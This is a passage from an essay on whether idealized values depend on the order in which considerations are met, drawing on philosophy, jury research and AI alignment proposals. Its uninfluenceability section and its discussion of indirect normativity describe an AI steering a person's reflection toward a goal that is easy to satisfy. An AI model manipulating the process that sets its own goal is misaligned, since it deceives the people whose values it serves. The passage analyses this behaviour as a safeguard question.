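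A model that reads considerations as an unordered set still writes its reasoning one word at a time. Suppose it tends to discuss A first, adopts X, and then gives X extra weight when it turns to B because it already holds X. Shuffling the inputs makes no difference, because the model still discusses A first. This order comes from the model's training, so it is harder to see than the order of a printed list.

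### A mind large enough for everything

The thinking itself would have no order only if the thinker held every relevant fact, argument and experience in mind at once. Nobody can do this, so anyone proposing this procedure has to imagine a version of the person with a much larger mind, and then explain why that version's values should count as the person's own.

Rosati's 1995 objection to ideal advisors concerns this explanation. What people can appreciate in a way of life depends partly on their own character. A timid person and a reckless one will appreciate different things in mountaineering, even if both know all the facts about it. An advisor who kept the timid person's character could not fully appreciate the reckless life. If the advisor gave up that character, they might appreciate both lives, but would judge them from a point of view that the timid person has no obvious reason to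 accept. Sobel's advisor had trouble taking in lives one after another, but Rosati's dilemma would remain even if the advisor took them all in at once. Don Loeb also criticized full-information theories of a person's good that year.

Peter Railton's version of the theory offers a partial answer. In his version, what matters is what the fully informed self would want the ordinary self to want in the ordinary self's position. A fully informed self who has come to love mountaineering can still recommend a quiet life to a timid ordinary self, just as doctors can recommend diets they would hate to follow themselves. This deals with differences in taste and circumstances. It is less helpful when the two selves disagree about what makes a life good, since the informed self's recommendation will reflect its own view.

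Carlsmith illustrates the distance between the two selves with a galaxy-brained version of himself, "galaxy Joe". Asked what is good about the tiny mirrored machines, galaxy Joe can say only that what they do is a little like happiness, and perhaps like abstract jazz. He thinks the closest short answer to whether the machines are conscious is no. Carlsmith would have galaxy Joe's values if he went through the same process, but he wonders whether this makes them his values now or whether galaxy Joe has become a stranger.

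Carlsmith tests the idea on other creatures. A sufficiently powerful process could turn a dog called Fido into a galaxy-sized mind with full information. Few owners deciding whether to put Fido down would think they should defer to that mind's wishes. He asks what makes people different. One answer is that people, unlike dogs, already wonder what they would think if they understood more, and want the answer to guide them. He is drawn to this view himself, and says there seems to be an answer to how he would feel about the machines if he really understood them. But wanting to understand a hard choice better does not commit someone to being guided by a mind they could not understand at all.

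Another reply is that galaxy Joe does not have to be the same person as Carlsmith. An idealizing subjectivist could require only some form of psychological continuity between them. Carlsmith accepts that this might be enough, although it would have to exclude brainwashing, which can also change a mind through a series of connected states.

A designer could also keep the mind closer to human size by giving it only the relevant information. Someone would then have to decide what is relevant, and whatever they left out could not influence the endpoint. An altruist, for example, might leave out an argument as irrelevant that an egoist would find decisive.

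Someone who could consider everything at once would still need a way to weigh it. Carlsmith argues that if facts alone cannot determine what people should want for its own sake, then having all the facts will not resolve their conflicts between values. The man with the expensive suit would still have to give up one of his three judgments. Freivogel's simulated agent had every argument from the beginning and could still reach different equilibria from the same starting point.

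A more cautious proposal enlarges the mind in small steps, with each version approving the next. Carlsmith thinks people could reasonably defer to this process over their present selves. The larger minds would develop from choices made by someone recognizably like the original person, which partly answers Rosati. But the steps bring back a sequence, which presenting everything at once was meant to avoid. Someone whose sympathy grows before their memory may approve different later steps from someone whose memory grows first, and the two could end up as very different minds by the time either could hold everything at once.

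## Postponing commitments that cannot be undone

People who enlarge their minds in small steps, or reflect over time in any other way, can change course as long as no step is irreversible. An early consideration does the most damage when someone acts on it in a way that can't be undone. Suppose an altruist reads a novel that turns her into an egoist, and she then spends all her savings on herself. A later argument may make her an altruist again, but she will have no savings left to give away.

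She could guard against this in three ways. She could treat her views as provisional until late in the reflection, save a copy of her mind from before the novel that is complete enough to restart, or keep her options open by leaving her savings in the bank. Each precaution can fail without the others. If the novel convinces her, the money in the bank will belong to an egoist, and restarting the copy would bring back the altruist but not any savings she had already spent.

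### When to form convictions

Gloor calls an opinion a conviction if the person guards it against drift. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he places ways of reflecting on a spectrum. People at the open-minded end try to learn as much as they can without favoring any view, and put off forming convictions. People at the conservative end have already made up their minds and have nothing to gain from reflection. Many people fall in between. They may be sure, for example, that they want to help others but undecided about whether it is good to create more happy people. Reflection has to produce a result, so even an open-minded person must become more conservative as their reflection nears its end.

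A moral realist can say that people should form moral convictions once they know enough to see the correct answers. Gloor thinks that moral realism is probably false, and argues that no moment is right for everyone. One reason he gives is that people must make judgment calls before they begin reflecting, such as whom to reflect with and whether to alter their own minds. If they are qualified to make those decisions, they may also be qualified to form some moral convictions that early. His other reason is that people are more familiar with basic moral questions than with designing a long series of thought experiments in virtual reality, so their moral intuitions may be more reliable.

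These reasons show that nobody can begin reflecting without making some commitments. They are less persuasive as reasons for making large commitments, because a person can choose which book to read first without deciding what to live for. Gloor also concedes that human fallibility counts against both policies. People who would make mistakes during a long reflection could equally make them by forming convictions now.

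The timing of a conviction can change the endpoint even if the order of considerations stays the same. Take the earlier considerations A (3 points for X), B (4 for Y) and C (2 for Y), and add D (2 for X). The person meets them in the order A, B, D, C. This time, suppose she becomes attached to a view only by forming a conviction. She forms one conviction, in favor of whichever view is ahead at the time, and that view gets a bonus of 2 points.

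| She forms her conviction after | View ahead at that moment | Final points | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, by 3 to 0 | X 7, Y 6 | X |
| B | Y, by 4 to 3 | X 5, Y 8 | Y |
| D | X, by 5 to 4 | X 7, Y 6 | X |
| C | Y, by 6 to 5 | X 5, Y 8 | Y |

Waiting longer can move her away from the verdict she would reach by waiting until the end. If she waits for B she ends at Y, but if she also waits for D she ends at X. If she waits for all four considerations, their order doesn't matter, because Y is then ahead by 6 to 5 whichever came first. An idealized thinker can wait for the last consideration because the list is complete by definition, but a living person who has heard three arguments can't tell whether there is a fourth.

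A commenter on the post was reluctant to form convictions while so confused about matters like consciousness, and hoped that technology would one day make it possible to think of better arguments. The commenter saw hard-coding a conviction as the only way to keep it against a persuasive new argument, and that seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people occasionally will anyway. In the example, this would mean a smaller bonus, and with a bonus of less than 1, every row of the table would end at Y. The timing of a conviction therefore matters less when it is lightly held.

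Gloor accepts that some people have good reasons to commit early. They may know the alternatives well and doubt they could protect a view they care about from unwanted drift during a long reflection. The altruist who has heard about the novel is in this position, but so is an egoist who has heard about a different novel that turns readers into altruists. If both committed early, each would keep the values they started with, and those could depend on which arguments they happened to encounter first.

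### What jurors do while they wait

Withholding conviction would be of limited use if people still came to favor one side and let that bias how they judged what they heard next. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo of Cornell University looked for this effect among mock jurors in 2001. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes their first experiment, in which 126 students read the background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits of a mock civil case, and another 122 read similar material. A second study used prospective jurors. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports that both groups distorted new evidence in favor of whichever side they already thought was ahead.

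Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. In *Understanding pretrial publicity*, Hope, Memon and McGeorge contrast it with judging new evidence by what it proves. The mock jurors distorted evidence before reaching a verdict, and HealthDay (2001) reports that this finding raises doubts about whether judges can rely on telling jurors not to decide too soon. However, experimenters usually have to ask jurors which side is ahead, and answering may strengthen a preference that would otherwise have stayed weak.

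Distortion can be harder to overcome than a fixed bonus, because it weakens every new opposing argument, while the bonus counts only once. Suppose A supports X with a strength of 3, and ten further considerations each support Y with a strength of 1. With a fixed bonus of 2, X starts at 5 points for someone who meets A first, and Y overtakes it at the sixth of the ten. If she instead discounts anything that counts against the leading view by three-quarters, the ten considerations add up to only 2.5 points, and X stays ahead.

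Courts traditionally forbid jurors to discuss a case before final deliberations, for fear that they will make up their minds too early. In 1995 the Arizona Supreme Court decided to let jurors in civil trials discuss the evidence during recesses, provided that all of them were present and they reserved judgment on the outcome. *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* (Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman, 2000) reports a field experiment on this reform.

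Four of the state's courts randomly assigned civil trials to allow or forbid these discussions. *Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) summarizes results from 161 trials, 85 that allowed discussions and 76 that forbade them. After the trial, jurors reported when they had started to lean toward one side and when they had changed direction.

| Result | Discussions allowed | Discussions forbidden |
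|---|---|---|
| Jurors who began to lean during the opening statements or the evidence | 51% | 52% |
| Jurors who changed direction during final deliberations | 39% | 38% |
| Juries whose verdict matched the judge's view of the evidence | 82% | 86% |

These differences don't suggest that discussion made jurors decide sooner or worse. About half favored a side before the closing arguments whether or not they could discuss the case, so silence did not keep jurors neutral. But many jurors in both groups changed direction at the very end, which suggests that early leanings often don't last.

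The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Jurors had to remember how their opinions had developed, and the two groups behaved more alike than their instructions would suggest. Among the juries that were free to talk, 31% reported no discussions before deliberating, while 14% of the jurors under the traditional rule admitted discussing the case with other jurors anyway. *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* does report that discussion affected how certain jurors were of their preferences when deliberations began.

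Staying silent may even let early mistakes persist. In *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues set out the reformers' argument that a juror who misunderstands one piece of evidence may misread what follows, and that other jurors can prevent this only if they hear about the misunderstanding in time. Similarly, someone who reflects for years without voicing a tentative view would avoid becoming attached to a public position, but nobody could tell them if the view rested on an early misreading.

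### Returning to an earlier self

Saving a copy of the mind is useful even if the attempt to withhold conviction fails. The thinker keeps accumulating experience and returns to the saved state only if something goes wrong, whereas in the resetting procedure she returned to the same state before every consideration. The altruist could read the novel, become an egoist, restart from the copy, and consider the remaining arguments in a different order.

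But once she is an egoist, she will not think that anything has gone wrong, and will have no reason to restore a copy of herself that gives money away. Someone else would have to decide, or she would have to decide beforehand, for example by leaving an instruction to restore the copy if she ever stops being an altruist. That instruction would work, but it protects altruism because she was an altruist when she wrote it, and it would undo even a change of mind that came from an excellent argument.

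Copies of a person could also take the risk. Carlsmith imagines copies who supervise an explorer while the explorer tries something that might go badly wrong. A reader suggested that the supervisor should see the explorers' conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test confirming that they had not come across a dangerous idea. This might catch an explorer who knew that an idea was dangerous and wanted to spread it, but a sincere egoist would pass, because they would believe they had found a better way to live rather than a dangerous idea.

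Copies can also provide information without taking over. Gloor describes experiments with simulated copies of a person's younger self, which would reveal what that person would have valued had they read the moral philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before it. The copies would write reports, which the person could read before forming any convictions. This is a good way to discover order dependence, but the person still has to decide which copy to believe, and has already read these writers in one of the two orders.

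Christiano, in his reply to Carlsmith's essay, proposed enlarging a mind in small steps, with each version approving the next. The early steps would fix what is most obviously broken, perhaps by removing the risk of extinction or some destructive kinds of conflict. People in that safer position could then work out how to idealize themselves further, probably better than people can now. Christiano wanted the steps because many possible idealized selves would approve of themselves, so self-approval alone is a poor reason to trust one.

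He also acknowledged that the simple version of the proposal quickly loses its value once the urgent problems are dealt with, and that people then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. He admitted that even the apparently simple steps depend on values, because a human being is not a single coherent entity and different ways of idealizing a person could balance their conflicting desires differently. For instance, resting before making a decision may weaken someone's anger about an injustice and strengthen their desire to get along with everyone.

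Small steps can also add up to a large change. Suppose each version of a person will approve a successor only if the two agree on at least 99 of 100 moral questions. If each step changes the answer to a different question, the hundredth successor will disagree with the original person on all 100, though no version approved more than one change. The original person could prevent this drift by keeping a saved copy with the power to veto any step, but the copy would also block every improvement that the original could not understand.

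### Keeping options open in the world

Someone who changes her mind many times can do little lasting harm if she doesn't act on her views. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for CEV includes this precaution. Some of humanity's possible futures may depend on decisions people have not yet made. Where this makes humanity's course unpredictable, he wrote, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision".

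He had a similar rule for an AI in its early stages. If extrapolated wishes become too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI leaves the problem pending rather than guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

An undated remark by Yudkowsky applies the idea more directly to order dependence. If extrapolation can settle in more than one place, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing avenue is a way to reach a result that is good enough. This partly answers Marcello's question about what to do with moral reasoners that have more than one basin of attraction. The AI should keep a good version of each endpoint within people's reach and leave the choice to them.

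Postponing irreversible commitments leaves the choice open only where the outcomes favored at the different endpoints can coexist for a while. Suppose the donor owns a wetland that is the only possible site for the wildlife sanctuary she favors at X, the hospital she favors at Y or the museum she favors at Z. She can drain the wetland later, but she can't bring the wildlife back once she has. Keeping her options open therefore means leaving the wetland alone, which is almost exactly what she would do at X.

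Waiting also harms some endpoints more than others. The wildlife loses nothing while she reflects, and the museum's paintings can probably stay in storage, but some patients whom the hospital would have saved will die. Some options may also expire, for example if the only surgeon willing to run the hospital retires. A policy of avoiding irreversible acts thus favors values that can be served later. The stated reason for the policy is that a mistake is less bad if someone can correct it, but someone who ends at Y could reply that letting a patient die is as irreversible as draining a wetland.

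### How long to wait

Gloor's rule is that reflecting now is worthwhile if the value of the information outweighs what the person loses by not yet acting on their present, less certain views. The rule is easiest to apply when the person's values are settled. Suppose the donor has already decided to save lives. She can support an existing charity, which is worth 60, or found the hospital, which is equally likely to be worth 90 or 30, depending on whether the town can find enough nurses. If she acts now, either choice is worth 60 on average.

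She would learn about the nurses in one round of inquiry. She would then found the hospital if it was worth 90 and support the charity if it was not, for an average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75. A second round, about the best site and the best charity, would raise the average to 80. Each round causes a loss of 10, because patients go without treatment in the meantime.

| Rounds of waiting | Average value of her choice | Cost of waiting | Net value |
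|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| One | 75 | 10 | 65 |
| Two | 80 | 20 | 60 |

She should stop after one round. The first adds 15 for a cost of 10, while the second adds only 5 for the same cost.

The calculation works because every figure in the table is measured by lives saved. When she is reflecting on what to value, the standard itself is in dispute. Suppose a round of reflection raises the value of her choice from 60 to 75 by the standards of Y, but lowers it to 55 by the standards of X. After subtracting the 10 lost by waiting, waiting is worth 65 by Y's standards and 45 by X's, so she should wait if Y is right and act now if X is. She can't find out which is right by waiting, because waiting could lead her to either one. Averaging the two figures would again require a common scale.

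She also cannot simply score each choice by whatever values she holds at the end, because the best use of a round would then be to read whatever made her values easiest to satisfy. If she came to care only about daydreaming, for example, she could achieve everything she wanted with almost no effort.

### Goals that the learner cannot steer

AI designers face the same problem when a system has to learn its goal while pursuing it. If the system scores itself by the goal it ends up with, it can get a high score by steering the learning process toward an easy goal or by avoiding learning. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg proposed a formal requirement called uninfluenceability to prevent this.

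The requirement is that the system learns about its goal only by learning facts about the world. There must be a fixed rule η that links each way the world could be to a goal, or to probabilities for several goals. Let h be everything the system has done and observed, let w₁, …, wₘ be the possible worlds, and let η(g, w) be the probability of goal g in world w. The learning process is uninfluenceable if, for every history h,

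P(g given h) = P(w₁ given h) η(g, w₁) + … + P(wₘ given h) η(g, wₘ).

The system's actions affect what evidence it sees, but they can't change which of these worlds it has been in all along, so it can't expect any plan to make a goal more probable on average than it is now. Armstrong and his colleagues call this weaker property unriggability, and every uninfluenceable process has it.

Suppose the donor has not yet considered A or B, and an AI assistant will present them to her. If she hears A first, she will end at X and ask for the sanctuary. If she hears B first, she will end at Y and ask for the hospital. The assistant would score 9 for a sanctuary, which is easy to set up, and 4 for a hospital. The designers have to choose a rule that determines the assistant's goal.

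| Rule for the assistant's goal | Can the assistant steer it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the donor asks for in the end | Yes | It presents A first and founds the sanctuary |
| What she would ask for if she heard A first | No | Sanctuary |
| What she would ask for if she heard B first | No | Hospital |
| One of those two answers, chosen by a coin toss that the assistant can't affect | No | Each with a 50% chance |

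Only the rule in the top row fails the requirement. The others refer to facts about the donor, or about her and a coin, which the assistant can discover but not change. This protection is valuable because someone who controls the order of arguments should not profit from choosing it.

However, uninfluenceability does not remove order dependence. Three rules satisfy the requirement but give different results, two of them by building a particular order into η. Idealizing subjectivists still have to specify which runs count before they can use the requirement. Even a rule that assigned X in every world would satisfy it, since nothing the assistant did could change that assignment.

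### The default in the meantime

Someone who postpones a decision still has to live by some values until she makes it. Suppose the donor waits until she can weigh A and B together, and lives by X in the meantime. She may have chosen X only for convenience, and may keep reminding herself that it is provisional. But if living by X gives it the usual bonus for attachment, X has 3 + 2 = 5 points when she decides, and beats Y's 4 points from B. Had she not lived by X, Y would have won by 4 to 3. Her interim arrangement has then had the same effect as an early verdict. Societies that postpone a decision also need interim arrangements.

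If she instead lived by some view Z that neither consideration supports, Z would have only its bonus of 2 points, and Y would still win. But attachment may grow with time, as in Gloor's model. If the bonus rises by 2 with every round of waiting, Z ties with Y after two rounds and leads by 6 to 4 after three. So the longer she waits to decide, the more likely she is to keep whatever view she chose carelessly at the start.

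Taking turns would be fairer. If she spent equal time living by X and by Y, and each gained the same bonus, Y would win 6 to 5, which is the right result if attachment should make no difference. This might work for a diet or a way of spending weekends. It would not work for the wetland, because she can leave it wild for a year and then drain it, but not the other way around.

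## Reflecting in a protected environment

Someone who postpones every irreversible choice can still have their values changed by things irrelevant to the question, such as a war, a shortage of money, or a person who profits from changing their mind. A protected environment is meant to keep such influences out. Some proposals would protect one person, usually a simulated one, while others would protect all of humanity for thousands of years.

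### A simulated person with unlimited computing power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would work it out, instead of writing the goal down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described what was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

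The proposal defines a person mathematically, as a model that explains detailed scans of their brain. It then places this person in a hypothetical virtual environment with unlimited computing power, where they can take as long as they like to work out what the AI should do. At the end they define a score, and the AI's goal is to make that score as high as possible.

Participants in the online discussion *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* point out that the AI only has to reason about what the person would probably decide, so nobody has to run this simulation. For example, the AI could infer that the person wouldn't want it to torture anyone, even if it knew very little else about the score.

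The simulated person would need protection from the AI, because the AI's task would be easier if the person defined a score that was easy to maximize. One participant feared that the AI could influence the person to do this, since the person might be thinking about how the AI would behave. Another replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI, at least until the person knew enough to allow it safely. This restriction has the same purpose as the uninfluenceability requirement, which stops a system from steering the process that sets its goal.

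Isolation could also damage the person's judgment. Another reader imagined kidnapping someone, shutting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on a single moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably start by making their surroundings extremely pleasant. They could then create a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth.

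That deals with the misery, but the reader pointed out that someone who builds her environment from scratch will make early decisions that affect later ones. If she starts by creating a dozen copies of herself, they will help her choose the community's next members, and they will share her opinions about who is worth listening to. If she instead starts with a dozen dead philosophers, she will choose the next members on their advice. Both communities are safe and pleasant, and each could consider every argument there is, but they may reach different conclusions.

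*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, another response to Christiano's proposal, finds that building the simulation involves similar choices. Different physical surroundings help different people think, so it seems plausible to simulate touch and movement too. Deciding what to include also means deciding what is relevant to ethical reasoning, and over hundreds of subjective years the conclusions could depend heavily on these decisions.

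*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* recommends doing without the simulated people. Researchers would work out the decision procedure that human brains use, improve it by its own standards, and give the result to the AI. Nobody would then have to choose surroundings or companions for simulated people. But if the procedure has several standards, such as consistency and respect for strong intuitions, the result might still depend on which one the researchers applied first.

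### Gloor's judgment calls

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes an environment he would like to reflect in. The person reflecting lives somewhere comfortable, perhaps a lakeside mansion, with a superintelligent adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries not to favor any values. The person can talk to simulated philosophers, study how other people's reflection turned out, and test themselves for bias by simulating a life with a different gender, ethnicity or social class. If a simulated copy of the person has an insight too hard to put into words, the person can let the copy make the final decision. Eventually someone has to give the adviser a precise statement of the person's values.

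Before reflecting, the person has to decide who else should be there. Years alone could make them lonely and bored, which might affect their conclusions. But if they bring friends, they may come to sympathize with the friends' values or want to impress them. Protecting the person from hunger doesn't remove this influence, so their conclusions could still depend on whether they live with utilitarians or monks.

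Anyone setting up a protected environment also has to decide whether to keep any competition in it. Gloor cites a remark by Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, that people's discussions are closely tied to competing for resources and signaling qualities such as intelligence and loyalty. Without these pressures, a person might think more carefully. But they might also adopt extreme values that competition would have discouraged, and that they could never bring themselves to live by in ordinary circumstances.

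The judgment call about urgency seems hardest. Gloor quotes Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, on the desperation of realizing that you would gladly devote your life to the world's hundredth biggest problem if there weren't 99 bigger ones. Many people become committed altruists out of something like this feeling. In the mansion, the outside world is on pause. No one there is poor or ill, and there are no factory farms to shut down, so a person is less likely to build an identity around fighting these problems. Gloor compares reflection in these conditions to writing the novel one has always wanted to write.

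If the desperation was panic, the person will judge better without it. But if it was an accurate sense of how bad things are, the environment has removed a consideration along with the distractions. The designers could restore it by having the person spend a simulated month in a refugee camp, but they would have to decide when. A person who goes there first may judge every later argument about art or knowledge by comparison with the camp, while one who goes last may already have settled on a life of art.

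Gloor also lists ways in which the reflection could fail, and only one of them clearly involves an enemy outside. Attackers might simulate a person's environment in the hope of influencing the result. The other dangers can arise inside the mansion, some of them because it offers so much:

- The person may find the surroundings so strange, or the options so numerous, that they have a breakdown or pick some values just to be finished.
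- The copies in the experiments may refuse to cooperate.
- A person who asks for a simulation to learn about kinds of pleasure may stay in it for centuries and forget why they went in.
- The adviser may wrongly believe that it knows the person's values better than they do, and steer them toward its own idea of them.
- An argument or experience may be persuasive only because it exploits a weakness in the human mind. Gloor's example is a candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would feel that they had discovered a moral truth about candy.

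Better protection from outside influences would not solve these problems. The designers could remove the candy, but then they would be deciding in advance which experiences are allowed to change someone's values. The altruist who wanted to keep the novel about egoism out of her reflection was asking to make the same kind of decision.

### What protection does about order

A protected environment is a good remedy for some kinds of path dependence. Marcello's objection was partly about coffee and mood, and a well-run mansion could serve everyone coffee at the same time and wait for bad moods to pass. Two runs with the same order of considerations would then be much less likely to end differently by accident.

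Protection does not stop the order of considerations from affecting where a person ends up. In the running example with A and B, the effect comes only from attachment to the view a person already holds, not from war, poverty or deceit. Even in perfect safety, a person who meets A first ends at X, and a person who meets B first ends at Y.

Protection can even reveal an effect of order that was previously hidden. Suppose a political campaign outside the mansion constantly repeats that X is true, which gives X another 3 points from the start.

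| Setting | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| With the campaign | X | X |
| Protected from the campaign | X | Y |

With the campaign, each person starts at X. By the time they hear B, X has at least 3 + 2 = 5 points, counting the usual bonus of 2, and Y has 4, so everyone ends at X for a bad reason. If half of them hear B first, half end at Y once the campaign stops. This is an improvement, since a person's values should not depend on who can afford a campaign, but their values now depend on the order in which they hear two arguments.

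The environment also has to present material in some order. An adviser who is asked what to read first must recommend something, and a library has to put some books nearest the door. A reader made this point in the discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), asking whether someone who plans to solve ethics by first learning a lot of facts should start with world history, Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy or the posts on LessWrong. Everything a person learns affects how they see what they learn later. The reader doubted that even a perfect memory and enormous intelligence would guarantee every idea a fair hearing regardless of when it came, and asked what a fair hearing would be.

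The adviser could choose the order at random, or have copies of the person read in many different orders. Earlier sections describe both remedies, and a protected environment is a convenient place to use them because nothing outside forces the person to hurry. But the environment alone only ensures that the person can finish, undisturbed, in whatever order they follow.

### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed protecting humanity's reflection in a similar way. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* summarizes the theory of history behind the proposal, which Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) divides into three stages. The first began in 1945 and is a time of constant danger. Ord puts the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. If people reduce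 this risk to near zero and keep it there, they can begin the second stage, the long reflection, in which they work out what is valuable. In the third stage, they act on the answer.

In an interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. He considers that a short time for a species that may survive for billions of years, and it is 0.001% of one billion years. Ord wrote in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the process should ideally take thousands of years. He has calculated that humanity could wait at most millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

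During this time people would avoid irreversible actions. The standard example is settling distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would eventually prevent any message or ship from Earth from reaching the settlers, even at the speed of light. Another is building a superintelligent AI that resisted every later attempt to change it. Everyday life, politics and most research could continue. Ord suggests developing narrower and safer tools in the meantime, citing Wikipedia and theorem-proving programs as models.

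Some people have been confused about whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligence. MacAskill spoke in the interview of having "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". Ord says he had always pictured it coming before, and thinks MacAskill had too, partly because humanity does not need to take the risk of building superintelligence. Viatopia, a more recent idea that generalizes the long reflection to any state of the world from which people are likely to reach a very good future, explicitly comes after. The timing matters for order because, if superintelligence comes first, whoever builds it may decide what kind of society does the reflecting and which questions it takes up.

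Nobody has fixed an end date. The reflection could end when people agree on what is valuable, or when they hold different views that they can all pursue side by side. If neither happens, they could fall back on an arrangement they had accepted in advance, such as dividing up resources or holding a vote. One possible test is to continue as long as new arguments are still changing people's minds. This is a sensible way to avoid stopping too soon, but in the example with A and B, people who considered A first and people who considered B first would both stop changing their minds after the second argument, so the reflection would end while they still disagreed.

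### Deliberation and competition

Waiting is difficult when rivals can gain an advantage by moving first. Christiano addresses this problem in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking and talking about what to want, including learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AI systems take it over, and that people will end up with whatever values help them win.

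Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could pause their competition until they have worked out what they want, but that would mean stopping even economic growth that might put one of them ahead. Christiano suggests separating competition from reflection instead. Alice and Bob would each have a trustworthy AI to earn money, defend them and keep the competition from disturbing them. They could then reflect at their own pace, and afterwards tell their AIs how to use whatever they had won.

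Christiano doubts that the separation could ever be complete, because persuasion is part of both activities. Alice and Bob need to hear each other's arguments, but each also has a reason to mislead the other, and to become smarter quickly to get better at it. They could avoid this by reflecting apart for a long time, but he notes that they would then learn nothing from each other, and that one of them might come back hostile.

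Reflecting separately can also create order dependence. Suppose Alice knows only A, Bob knows only B, and they meet after forming their views. Attachment keeps Alice at X when she hears B and Bob at Y when he hears A. They still disagree, even though both have now heard A and B presented honestly. The separation protected them from manipulation, but it also meant that neither heard the other's best argument until they were already attached to a view.

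Even without manipulation, a conversation between two competitors is affected by who is winning. While neither knows who will win, both have a reason to agree that the winner should treat the loser well. The winner loses that reason once the result is clear. Christiano considers some admittedly strange solutions, such as dividing the winnings according to a prediction of what the two would have agreed to had they never learned the result. The division would then no longer depend on whether they finished negotiating before or after the competition was decided.

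Christiano also worries about losing the benefits of competition, which now tends to take resources away from people who never think about how to use them, communities that reason badly, and people careless enough to harm themselves. If they all kept their full share however badly they deliberated, they could spend vast resources on projects that nobody really likes. He favors separation on balance, but would like to keep some harmless forms of competition, such as countries competing to be the best place to live.

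A commenter asked whether deliberation had progressed this far only because of competition. Christiano put the losses from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid at about 10%, and guessed that competitive pressure might halve those losses. He put the losses from harder mistakes at another 10%, and thought competition would do little to prevent most of those. Another participant thought total losses could easily exceed 50%. None of them had data, and it is unclear where such data could come from.

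### Losing contact with reality

The long reflection faces the same worry on a larger scale. People who build bridges or run businesses find out when they are wrong, and this may train habits of careful thought that they also need in philosophy. In a society without war or growth, where nobody's living depends on being right, the ideas that spread might be those that are fun to believe or make people look good. Without growth, one person can also gain only if another loses, so people may use moral arguments to fight over who deserves more. Japan was mostly peaceful during the more than two centuries when it shut out most of the world, but its moral philosophy did not obviously benefit.

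MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* contains part of a reply. He wants a variety of cultures, with fairly free movement between them, so that people can show which societies are better by moving to them. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, particularly by the powerful. Migration would test societies, but imperfectly. A country whose citizens had no children might be delightful to live in and attract people from everywhere, but it would depend on other countries to keep raising children. MacAskill also wants to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest, so the most attractive country might have to close its borders just when the test was giving a clear result.

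The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that the long reflection would need an intrusive world government, and that people might grow so used to living under it that they never ended it. Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed the version that critics such as Hanson attack, in which all new technology has to wait until someone proves it safe or until the reflection is over. Only radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy would have to wait, so engineers and shopkeepers could go on making mistakes and correcting them.

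This seems a good answer to the worry about stagnation, but only a partial answer to Hanson. A ban on a few things can still require strict enforcement if a single violation would defeat it. One group that secretly launched self-replicating probes could claim other galaxies for good, whatever everyone else had agreed. Stocker stresses how tempting this would be, since those who broke the agreement would gain at once, while those who kept it would be sacrificing for people 500 generations away. He expects that only an authoritarian government could maintain the agreement.

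The length of the period makes this harder. If there were a one in 10,000 chance each year that someone would break the agreement, the agreement would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. For it to have a 99% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million.

Stocker considers whether a computer could complete the reflection sooner. By the estimates he cites, all humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second, so it could repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second. The reflection might then take days, which leaves much less time for anyone to break the agreement. He objects that people would first have to design and build the machine, and that they could make the fateful mistakes while doing so.

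### Preserving options by using some of them up

Stocker's main objection is that humanity could not reach the long reflection without first making some of the decisions it is supposed to examine. For example, people might need a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, to remove the risk of nuclear war. They might also need to enhance their minds to reason well enough, and to live for thousands of years to be patient enough. People would want to think for a long time before making any of these changes, and some may be impossible to undo.

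Keeping humanity's options open may require an institution strong enough to stop anyone from closing them, but such an institution could itself make some values permanent. A weaker institution would be less dangerous, though it might fail to stop a war or a launch.

Stocker illustrates the danger with Aristotle, who defended slavery by arguing that some people could have the good things in life only if others were slaves. A society that had reached safety through a world government might produce philosophers who were equally sure that good lives depend on world governments. Suppose either a single ruler or a treaty among many states could end the risk of nuclear war. Children would grow up under one system or the other long before they read any philosophy. After 10,000 years, each society might have considered every argument for and against both systems, but it would have heard the case for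 its own system first.

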